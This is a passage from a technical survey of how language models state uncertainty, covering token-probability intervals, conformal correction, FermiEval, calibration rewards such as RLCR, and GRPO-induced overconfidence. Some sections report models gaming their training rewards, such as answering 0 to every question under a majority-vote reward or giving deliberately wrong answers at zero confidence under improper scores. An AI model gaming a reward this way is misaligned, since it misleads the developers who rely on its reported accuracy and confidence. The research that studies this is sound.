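These methods all give prediction intervals for quantities. If we ask a model 100 times whether it will rain tomorrow and it says yes 60 times, we get a single probability of 60%, not a range of probabilities.

### Reading the token probabilities

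A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so if the answer fits in one token, a single query is enough to see the distribution over answers. Epstein and colleagues asked for answers as whole-number exponents of ten and took the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, then added exponents to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the target. The range ran from the lowest exponent in the set to the highest.

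For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 45% to exponent 13, 25% to 12, 15% to 14, 10% to 11 and 5% to 17. The first four add up to 95%, so the 90% interval is 11 to 14. A 95% interval must contain more than 95%, so it also includes 17 and runs from 11 to 17, even though 15 and 16 have no probability.

This method aims for the smallest set with enough probability, which is similar to the shortest interval. No score can elicit the shortest interval, but the method still works because the developer calculates the set from a distribution instead of rewarding the model for reporting it.

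A range is harder to compute when the answer spans several tokens. Llama-2-7B writes each digit as a separate token, so the first token's probabilities don't even show how many digits will follow. Written reasoning causes a different problem. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the probabilities at the answer token were saturated, probably because the uncertainty lay in which line of reasoning the model happened to write, and little remained by the time it reached the answer.

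### Comparing several models

When several models disagree, their predictions can be combined into a probability range. Each model gives one probability, and the lowest and highest are the ends of the range. If three models put the chance of rain at 50%, 62% and 70%, the range is 50% to 70%.

The best case for computing a range from single predictions is a set of models trained on resampled data. Suppose it rained on 7 of 10 similar days. We draw ten days at random from those ten, allowing repeats, train a model on them using the Brier score, and repeat this many times. The middle 90% of the models would predict a chance of rain between 50% and 90%. With 7,000 rainy days out of 10,000, the same procedure gives 69.2% to 70.8%. The width of the range depends on the amount of evidence, which no reward based on single outcomes could achieve, and each model is still rewarded only for a single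 probability.

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is infeasible, so developers compare a few existing models, or several runs of one model. Runs of one model share everything it learned, so their disagreement mostly reflects randomness in sampling. Separately trained models can also share mistakes, as the eight networks in Johnson and colleagues' image tests did.

The gap between the models' lowest and highest figures also tends to grow with the number of models, even when the evidence about the weather is the same. If the figures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average gap is about 8 points with three models, 15 with ten and 25 with a hundred.

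### Widening by past misses

Conformal correction takes intervals from any source and adjusts them using questions with known answers. For each past question $i$, with interval $l_i$ to $u_i$ and true value $y_i$, Epstein and colleagues compute

$$s_i = \max\{\,l_i - y_i,\; y_i - u_i\,\}.$$

Each example's score is the distance by which its interval missed the truth, or a negative number if the truth was inside. The method sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, as $q$. Each new interval then changes from $[l, u]$ to $[l-q, u+q]$.

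With 99 past questions and a 90% target, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If $q$ is 3 million people, an interval of 10 to 15 million becomes 7 to 18 million. If the original intervals were too wide, $q$ is negative and the intervals shrink.

The corrected interval is guaranteed to contain the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if the model is poor. If the order of the questions carries no information, the new question's miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked by size with the 99 old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which the correction covers.

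The correction's guarantee requires the new question to be like the old ones, so a correction learned from forecasts in a calm year has no guarantee in a financial crisis. The technical condition is exchangeability. *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI* (Caprio, 2025) illustrates it with the heights of children from a similar background, where the order of measurement should make no difference.

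The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, corrected intervals could cover the correct answer for 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, and still meet a 90% target. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a standard correction fitted to questions about inventions and landmarks together met its target overall, but not in each category.

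The coverage is also an average over possible sets of past questions, and a developer usually has only one. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied a related method that produces sets of answer options. With a 90% target, the coverage from a single split of the data typically ranged from 86% to 93.5%.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the result is narrow enough to be useful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), the sets of possible next tokens included the actual next token 91.2% of the time, but contained 847 tokens on average.

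The method can't correct a probability range, because measuring past misses requires true values and nobody observes the true chance of rain. Caprio does prove that, under certain conditions, a conformal region is the same as one derived from a set of probabilities. But the region's size depends on how the developer chose to measure misses, so the set behind it must depend on that choice too and isn't one that the model held beforehand.

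### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues tested stated intervals, token probabilities and conformal correction on FermiEval, their benchmark of Science Olympiad estimation questions whose answers are given as exponents of ten. It has 500 questions for training and 500 for testing.

They asked for 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% intervals with whole-number exponents as endpoints, in responses of fewer than 256 tokens. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which is listed as Grok-3-mini in the text but as a fast version of Grok 4 in the results table. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals contained the truth.

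Only GPT-4o-mini gave access to enough token probabilities for the second method. Its results were:

| Level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated (low is good) | Interval score, token probabilities | Interval score, stated then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

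Intervals computed from the token probabilities were wider than the ones the model wrote and much more likely to contain the true value. This suggests that the written intervals understated the model's uncertainty, although some of the extra width may come from filling gaps in each set of values to make a continuous interval. At the 90% level, coverage rose by 22 percentage points, but the score got worse.

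Conformal correction brought all the models close to their target coverage. It reduced the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. At 99%, the corrected scores were between 109 and 125, which were all better than the uninformative interval's score of 200.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that, on each query, a model takes its quantiles from only a randomly placed slice of its own distribution, containing a share $\beta$ of the probability. An interval meant to have coverage $1-\alpha$ would then have coverage $(1-\alpha)\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.66, the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals would have coverage of 59%, 63% and 65%, which is close to the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's intervals.

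The hypothesis implies a remedy, which is to ask the model for a 90% interval many times and take the 5% quantile of the lower ends. If $\beta$ is two thirds, for example, the lower ends would fall anywhere from the 3.3% quantile of the model's full distribution to the 36.7% quantile, depending on the slice. The 5% quantile of those lower ends would be at 3.3 + 0.05 × 33.3 ≈ 5%, which is the true 5% quantile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any $\beta$ if the hypothesis is right.

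Flat coverage is weak evidence for the tunnel hypothesis, though, because a model that ignores the requested level and always writes the same interval would produce the same pattern. Repeating each question would distinguish the two explanations, since the tunnel hypothesis predicts endpoints that vary a lot between queries.

FermiEval tested small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 that wrote short answers, so it is more useful as a test of methods than as a measure of what the best models can do now. Conformal correction has also worked on newer models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose stated 95% intervals for population statistics were far too narrow. After correction, the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model, reasoning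 effort and dataset.

Hobor and colleagues measured each miss in multiples of the interval's stated width, so that one correction could work for quantities of very different sizes. The corrected interval extends $q$ widths on each side of the model's best estimate, with $q$ typically between 2 and 5. They describe this as widening the intervals 2 to 5 times, but by their formula the new interval is $2q$ times as wide as the old one, typically 4 to 10 times.

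They recommend at least 15 past questions for each model and subject. That is too few for a 95% guarantee, because the rule would use the 16th smallest miss and there are only 15. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past questions, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. Their own groups had at most 30, and with 30 the largest miss determines the width of every corrected interval.

### Asking for a probability range

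The simplest way to get a probability range from a model is to ask for one. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible probability of each candidate answer. The lower probabilities for all the answers to a question couldn't add up to more than 1, and a program repeated the request until they met this limit. Yang and colleagues also computed ranges from the lowest and highest single probabilities across several models, or across five runs of one model.

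Nobody can compare such a range with a true probability, so the researchers checked whether its width changed as it should. In one test, GPT-5 mini had to work out a rule for scrambling words from examples. Each letter of the scrambled word could also randomly become lower case. An honest range should get narrower with more examples, because they make the rule clearer. It should stay about the same width with more of this random noise, even though the noise makes the output less predictable.

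That is roughly what happened. With 80 examples, raising the noise from 0 to 50% steadily lowered the model's single confidence figure but hardly changed the width of its ranges. With the noise fixed at 25%, adding examples reduced the model's errors and narrowed its ranges, but its confidence figure still showed high uncertainty. A reward based on single outcomes would not have taught the model to distinguish confidence from range width in this way. It may have learned to do so from the way people write about evidence and chance.

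They then used three sets of ordinary questions to test whether wrong answers tended to have wider ranges. The table shows how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over the three sets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure of uncertainty | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence figure | 80% | 70% |
| Single figure, after naming four possible answers | 80% | 71% |
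| Width of the prompted range | 80% | 74% |
| Width of the range across five runs | 82% | 68% |

The prompted range helped with Gemini and made no real difference with GPT-5. This test also depends only on the order of the widths. If a model doubled the width of all its ranges, the test results would stay the same, so the test can't show whether "50 to 70%" should have been "58 to 62%".

Yang and colleagues also compared the ranges with the answers the models chose when they had to pick one. The models most often chose the answer with the highest lower probability, as the worst-case rule recommends. Choosing by the highest upper probability, or by single probabilities, matched the models' choices less often. This is a useful consistency check, but they didn't test the midpoint of each range, which might have predicted the choices just as well. They also acknowledge that their method assumes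 the model understands the prompt and reports its uncertainty in a roughly rational way, which they can't fully verify.

### Whose range is it?

An interval based on repeated answers, token probabilities or a probe describes the model's own distribution. If honesty means matching the model's internal state, these intervals are good candidates for honest ranges, and training gave the model no reward for distorting them. But they can disagree with what the model writes, as they did for GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval. When they disagree, a developer who publishes the computed interval replaces the model's statement with a measurement of the model.

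A conformal interval is further from being the model's report, because its extra width comes from the developer's records and the model might assign almost no probability to the added part. The statement "In the past, intervals this wide contained the truth 90% of the time" describes the model and can be true even if the model's beliefs are badly wrong. A conformal interval may still be enough for a user who only wants reliable coverage.

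This distance from the model lets the correction undo some kinds of misreporting. Under Hobor and colleagues' version, if a model halved the width of all its intervals, each miss would count as twice as many widths, $q$ would double, and the final intervals would be the same. But if the model were overconfident only on certain topics, the correction would widen the intervals on every topic, and it can't restore information about which questions are hard.

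A range computed from several models is closer to a panel's joint report than to any one model's statement, and whether it is honest depends on who chose the models. A range that one model gives when prompted is plainly that model's own statement. Nothing rewards the model for either distorting that range or getting it right, and habits from other training, such as sounding confident, could carry over.

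### When the range feeds back into training

A range computed from a model trained to give single predictions stays honest only as long as the range isn't part of the reward. In majority voting, for example, developers who lack correct answers sometimes sample many answers from a model and reward those that match the most common one. Because this rewards agreement itself, agreement can stop being a good measure of the model's confidence.

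*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the model's most common answer rises to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, training will make it give the wrong answer every time. An interval computed from its repeated answers would then shrink to a point without the model having learned anything.

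*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to give 0 as its final answer to science questions regardless of their content. On a question about dissolving sugar in water, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0 and received the full reward because all its other attempts had also answered 0. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder version on competition mathematics, where agreement among the model's answers rose much faster under a voting reward than when the model trained on correct answers, and accuracy didn't keep up.

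Such training doesn't always fail. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that it can improve a model at first and then collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that whether votes can replace verified answers depends on whether the errors in the votes share a common direction across a batch of questions. But even where accuracy improves, the reward still pushes the model to agree with itself, so the spread of its answers stops measuring its doubt.

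For quantities, a developer can avoid this by scoring the computed interval against the truth with the interval score. For probability ranges, the impossibility theorems apply again once the reward depends on the range, because the lowest and highest figures from the several models then count as reports.

Conformal correction can also fail if the model trains on the same past questions that set the correction. Its misses on those questions shrink, and so does the correction, but its misses on new questions may be as large as before. After any further training, the developer needs fresh questions to measure the new model's misses.

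Feedback can also be indirect. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the narrowest ranges is selecting for narrow ranges, even if their width doesn't affect the reward in training.

### A predictor trained only to predict

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed an AI system built around a similar separation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that gives one probability for each statement. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed set of data and a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing the data). The proposal rules out any training signal that depends on what happens after the predictor's answers go into use, including choosing between versions of the predictor on that basis. Later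 events may enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The rule concerns the effects of the answers, so a developer could still score ranges against the fixed data. But this isn't necessary, because the predictor gives only single numbers and the ranges are calculated from them. If the predictor gives 60% and its error is at most 5 percentage points, the ideal posterior is between 55% and 65%. Bengio and colleagues point out that "the posterior is between 55% and 65%" is a definite mathematical claim once the data and the prior are fixed, even if the event itself is something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions.

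This range is for the unknown result of a calculation too large to carry out exactly. Its width comes from limited computing power, and with enough computing it would shrink to a single number, however thin the evidence was. The meteorologist's range is different because the meteorologist lacks the weights that the prior supplies here. Running the calculation with several priors would give a probability range, but someone would have to choose the priors.

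The proposal is a set of requirements and arguments, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how far the predictor is from the ideal posterior, and without that measurement nobody can work out how wide the range should be. They also accept that the predictor might hold information internally that it can't express in words, which a range calculated from its stated probabilities would leave out.

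## Can a language model be rewarded for stating its confidence honestly?

Language models usually answer a question with one name, date or number instead of a range. The simplest way to express doubt about such an answer is to add the probability that it is right. Strictly proper scores can reward honest probabilities, but the model also chooses the answer, so rewarding honest confidence can change how well it answers. Before 2025, researchers mostly prompted finished models for these probabilities or fine-tuned models to predict their own accuracy, and they often found that the models were overconfident. More recently, researchers have made the stated probability part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

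### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Under the usual right-or-wrong reward, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its average score is higher than the zero given for "I don't know".

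Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

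Their remedy is to penalize errors and announce the penalty in the question. The instructions name a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above it. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

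The same researchers tested this kind of scoring in a 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a cautious procedure, in which a model answered twice and said "I don't know" if the answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy scoring, the procedure lowered every model's score, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 1 for each error, the procedure raised every score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the procedure, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty therefore fixed the incentive, but it didn't make these models cautious enough. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring,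 so it doesn't show what training on such penalties would do.

A single threshold also shows only whether the model's confidence is above, say, 75%, not whether it is 76% or 99%.

### One point minus the squared gap

Damani and colleagues call their method "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR). It gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the result. An obvious worry is that a model could give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of zero, which makes the squared gap zero.

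Their theorem says that this doesn't pay. Whatever answer the model gives, the best confidence to state is the true chance $p$ that the answer is right. If the model states that chance honestly, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Both parts follow from the average reward. The expected squared gap is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, so the model earns

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

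The expected reward is largest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance $p$ that the answer is right. It then equals $p^2$, which rises with $p$. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, while a guess with an honest 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average. RLCR therefore rewards a model for giving its best guess and honestly stating how likely it is to be right, so it doesn't stop the model from guessing.

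The reward is closely related to the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, explain for a whole family of rewards. Imagine a separate quiz for every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. A model that states confidence $q$ enters its answer in all the quizzes with thresholds below $q$ and says "I don't know" in the rest. If the quiz with threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total reward is

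$$\int_0^q w(t)\,dt \;\text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt \;\text{ if wrong}.$$

With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, these come to $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which is the RLCR reward. This form shows why the theorem holds. Entering a quiz raises the expected reward only if $p$ is above the quiz's threshold, so the best confidence to state is $p$. An answer more likely to be correct also has a higher expected reward in every quiz entered.

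Damani and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a right answer earns $\lambda$ points and the penalty is any proper score $S$. Write $S(q,1)$ for the penalty if the answer is right and $S(q,0)$ for the penalty if it is wrong. When the confidence is honest, making the answer slightly more likely to be right changes the average reward at the rate

$$\lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0).$$

The accompanying change in stated confidence has no first-order effect, because honesty is already optimal. The reward favors the model's best answer as long as this rate is never negative. For the Brier score, $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$ is $1-2p$, which is at most 1, so one point for a right answer is just enough. Any other bounded proper score also works if $\lambda$ is large enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no number of points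 is enough for every $p$.

The next table gives the average reward for an answer with honestly stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a reward of 0 in every row.

| Reward | $p$ = 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| One point minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
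| One point minus the logarithmic penalty | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Wherever the figure is negative, a model earns more by being wrong on purpose.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. To make the model's stated confidence matter in training, they removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The researchers also trained a model on 15,000 maths problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

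| Model and training task | Reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
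| | RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
| | RLCR | 61.8% | 0.23 | 65.6% | 0.17 |

RLCR reduced accuracy little or not at all and improved calibration in every case. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.40 on the tasks outside HotpotQA, so the right-or-wrong reward increased the error and RLCR reduced it. RLCR also made the confidence figures more informative. After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 69% after RLCR.

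RLCR's confidence figures covered the whole scale, so the model hadn't just learned to give its average accuracy every time. The model rewarded only for correct answers nearly always gave 90 to 100%. That uniform overconfidence can look like good calibration on an easy test, as it did on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers prompted the right-or-wrong model to write this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was still only 0.09. Training a second model of the same size to judge the first model's answers gave an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, which is close to RLCR but requires running two large models.

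On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model still had a calibration error of about 0.2 and gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, so its confidence figures could add up to more than 100%.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

The theorem describes which behavior earns the most reward, but a training run may not find that behavior. Damani and colleagues built a task in which models find it easily. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and has to predict the next draw, so it is often very uncertain. It may also give the invalid answer "−1". With RLCR, the model was right 34% of the time and well calibrated. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. On HotpotQA, however, the same penalty did not have this effect,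 and accuracy was 59.5%.

Tan and colleagues found the problem on ordinary datasets too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with many rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. The table shows some of the accuracies.

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing evidence, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
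| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One point minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| One point minus the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes a deliberate error earn more reward than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. With that reward, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, so the model mostly made deliberate errors where it was least likely to succeed. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, a set of maths problems, so a developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed the flaw.

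Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward is safe in theory if and only if it is a weighted collection of quizzes, plus a constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. Giving the logarithmic score a weight of about 0.19 and keeping stated confidence from falling below 1 in 203 can make it safe in practice. They found no loss of accuracy with that weight.

Safe rewards all favour stating the true chance of being right, but they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. If every quiz has equal weight, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05. With equal weights, a model that can't learn its exact chance of success should therefore lean towards underconfidence. The trained models mostly differed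 in the predicted direction. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers affected the results.

A reward can train a model badly even if it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. With one such reward, which used equal weights, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was only 33%. RLCR's reward seems the better default because it kept accuracy close to that of right-or-wrong training in all these tests.

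### Several answers with confidences

A single answer with a confidence of 40% doesn't show which other answers make up the remaining 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write three different answers and a confidence for each. The model earns one point for every right answer, minus the average squared gap between each confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Some questions, such as which diagnoses are plausible for a patient, have several right answers. When only one answer can be right, the format rules require the confidences to add up to no more than 100%.

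They trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical cases, on HotpotQA with missing evidence and on programming tasks. On the medical cases, a set of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65 and took about three times as many tokens. The first answer in the set was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%, but its confidence was well calibrated, with an error of 0.01.

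Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA, where the first answer's error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though its three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. A lower total would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to give one. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model had before training and too little exploration to overcome it.

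The developer has to fix the number of answers, because a model that could choose the number would list as many as possible. Each extra answer with any chance of being right adds more to the expected points than it can add to the average squared gap.

### How rescaling rewards causes overconfidence

A model trained with a strictly proper score can still learn to misstate its confidence if the training algorithm changes the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes a response more likely if the resulting number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

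*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division causes overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. To see why, suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and the model gives a group of two forecasts, "70%" in one response and "80%" in the other. The reward is minus the Brier penalty, so higher is better.

| Weather | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Rescaled, 70% | Rescaled, 80% |
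|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.09 | −0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Dry | −0.49 | −0.64 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast has the better average reward because it earns slightly less than the higher forecast when it rains and much more when it stays dry. The division makes these two differences the same size, so the only thing that matters is which forecast earns more reward more often, and the higher one does so whenever it rains.

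The same thing happens in larger groups. If the forecasts lie close to a figure $m$, with a spread of $s$, and the true chance is $p$, the average push on $m$ without the division is proportional to

$$p(1-m) - (1-p)m = p - m,$$

which is zero when the forecast is honest. With the division, it is proportional to

$$\frac{p-(1-p)}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

This no longer depends on $m$, so the forecast keeps rising if the chance is above 50% and keeps falling if it is below. Rescaling turns a strictly proper score into something like the absolute error, which also favours reports of 0 or 100%. The calculation gives the same result for any smooth strictly proper score. Bereket and Leskovec suspected this but trained only with the logarithmic score.

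In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own probability, GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme figures allowed. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. The researchers then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Two other common algorithms, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave errors of 0.04 or less. All the models did about equally well at predicting which outcome was more likely, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

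The fix is to leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did. The division also causes problems for prediction intervals. The pinball loss is lowest at the 95% quantile because it penalizes being too low 19 times as much per unit as being too high. Dividing by the group's spread removes that difference, so an upper endpoint trained separately would end up at the median. For the interval score at the 90% level, a similar calculation gives about 40% coverage instead of 90%, if the two endpoints vary slightly and independently within each group.

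### From a single answer to a range

RLCR looks easy to extend to prediction intervals. The model could answer with a range and state the probability that the range contains the truth. It would earn the usual reward, with the answer counted as right if the truth lies inside the range.

If the model can choose the width of its range, it earns the most by giving one too wide to be useful. An honest report with success probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. For the population of a city, a range of 10 to 15 million with a 90% chance of containing the truth earns 0.81. A range of 8 to 18 million might have a 98% chance and earn 0.96. A range of zero to 10 billion, reported with 100% confidence, earns 1 because it is honest and calibrated, even though it gives no information about the city's population.

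This follows from the second part of the theorem. The reward favours the answer most likely to be right, which for ranges is the widest one. Replacing the Brier score with another safe score wouldn't help, because a safe reward is by definition never lower for an answer that is more likely to be right.

Penalizing width doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer subtracts $k$ per unit of width $w$, an honest report scores $p^2 - kw$. For a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the score is $(w/100)^2 - kw$, so the best answer is the whole range if $k$ is below 0.01 and a single point if $k$ is above it. For a normally distributed belief and $k = 0.1$, the best interval has 96% coverage when the standard deviation is 1 and 89% when it is 2. When it is 3, the best answer is a single point with a confidence of zero. The stated confidence is honest in every case,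 but the hardest questions still get the narrowest ranges, as they do when the reward is one point for a hit minus the width.

The developer has to fix part of the report before the model answers. One option is to fix the width of the range, for example by asking for the range 2 million people wide that is most likely to contain the population, together with its probability. RLCR then rewards both the best range of that width and an honest probability for it. The drawback is that the developer has to choose a suitable width without knowing how uncertain the model is. If the model's belief is normally distributed and the width is 2, the honest probability is 68% for a standard deviation of 1, but only 8% for a standard deviation of 10. For standard deviations of 0.2 or less, the probability is practically 100%, so good and excellent estimates get almost the same reported probability. For quantities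 of very different sizes, the developer could fix the ratio of the endpoints instead.

The developer can also fix both endpoints and ask for the probability that the population is between 10 and 15 million. The model then has no answer to choose, so the Brier score is enough without a point for being right. But it takes many such questions to find out where the population is likely to be. Asking about every threshold leads to the continuous ranked probability score, which requires a whole distribution.

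The developer can instead fix the confidence level by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles and using the interval score. The width can then vary with the model's uncertainty, which is usually what people want from a range. The drawback is that the question sets the probability, so the model no longer reports it. The developer also has to handle questions on different scales and very large penalties for bad misses. The level must stay fixed because a model that could choose it would score best by giving tiny intervals with almost no confidence. RLCR has the opposite problem when the model can choose the width.

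None of these repairs helps with a probability range, such as "50 to 70% sure that this answer is right". The answer is still either right or wrong, so the impossibility theorems apply to the confidence part of the reward. For example, if the penalty used whichever end of the range is closer to the result, the model could always avoid it by saying "0 to 100% sure", leaving only the right-or-wrong reward.

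A developer could still get a range from a model trained with RLCR by having it analyse the same answer several times and taking the lowest and highest confidence. When Damani and colleagues had their model analyse an answer repeatedly, the confidences usually differed little. A narrow spread shows that the model's confidence is stable, but not how much evidence supports it.

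## How often do language models' stated intervals contain the truth?

Anyone can ask a trained model for 90% intervals, wait for the true values and count how many fall inside the intervals. This test works for quantities but not for probability ranges. In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues reported that small models' 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time. Larger models did better in 2026, though on different questions, and their intervals were still too narrow.

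### QuantSightBench

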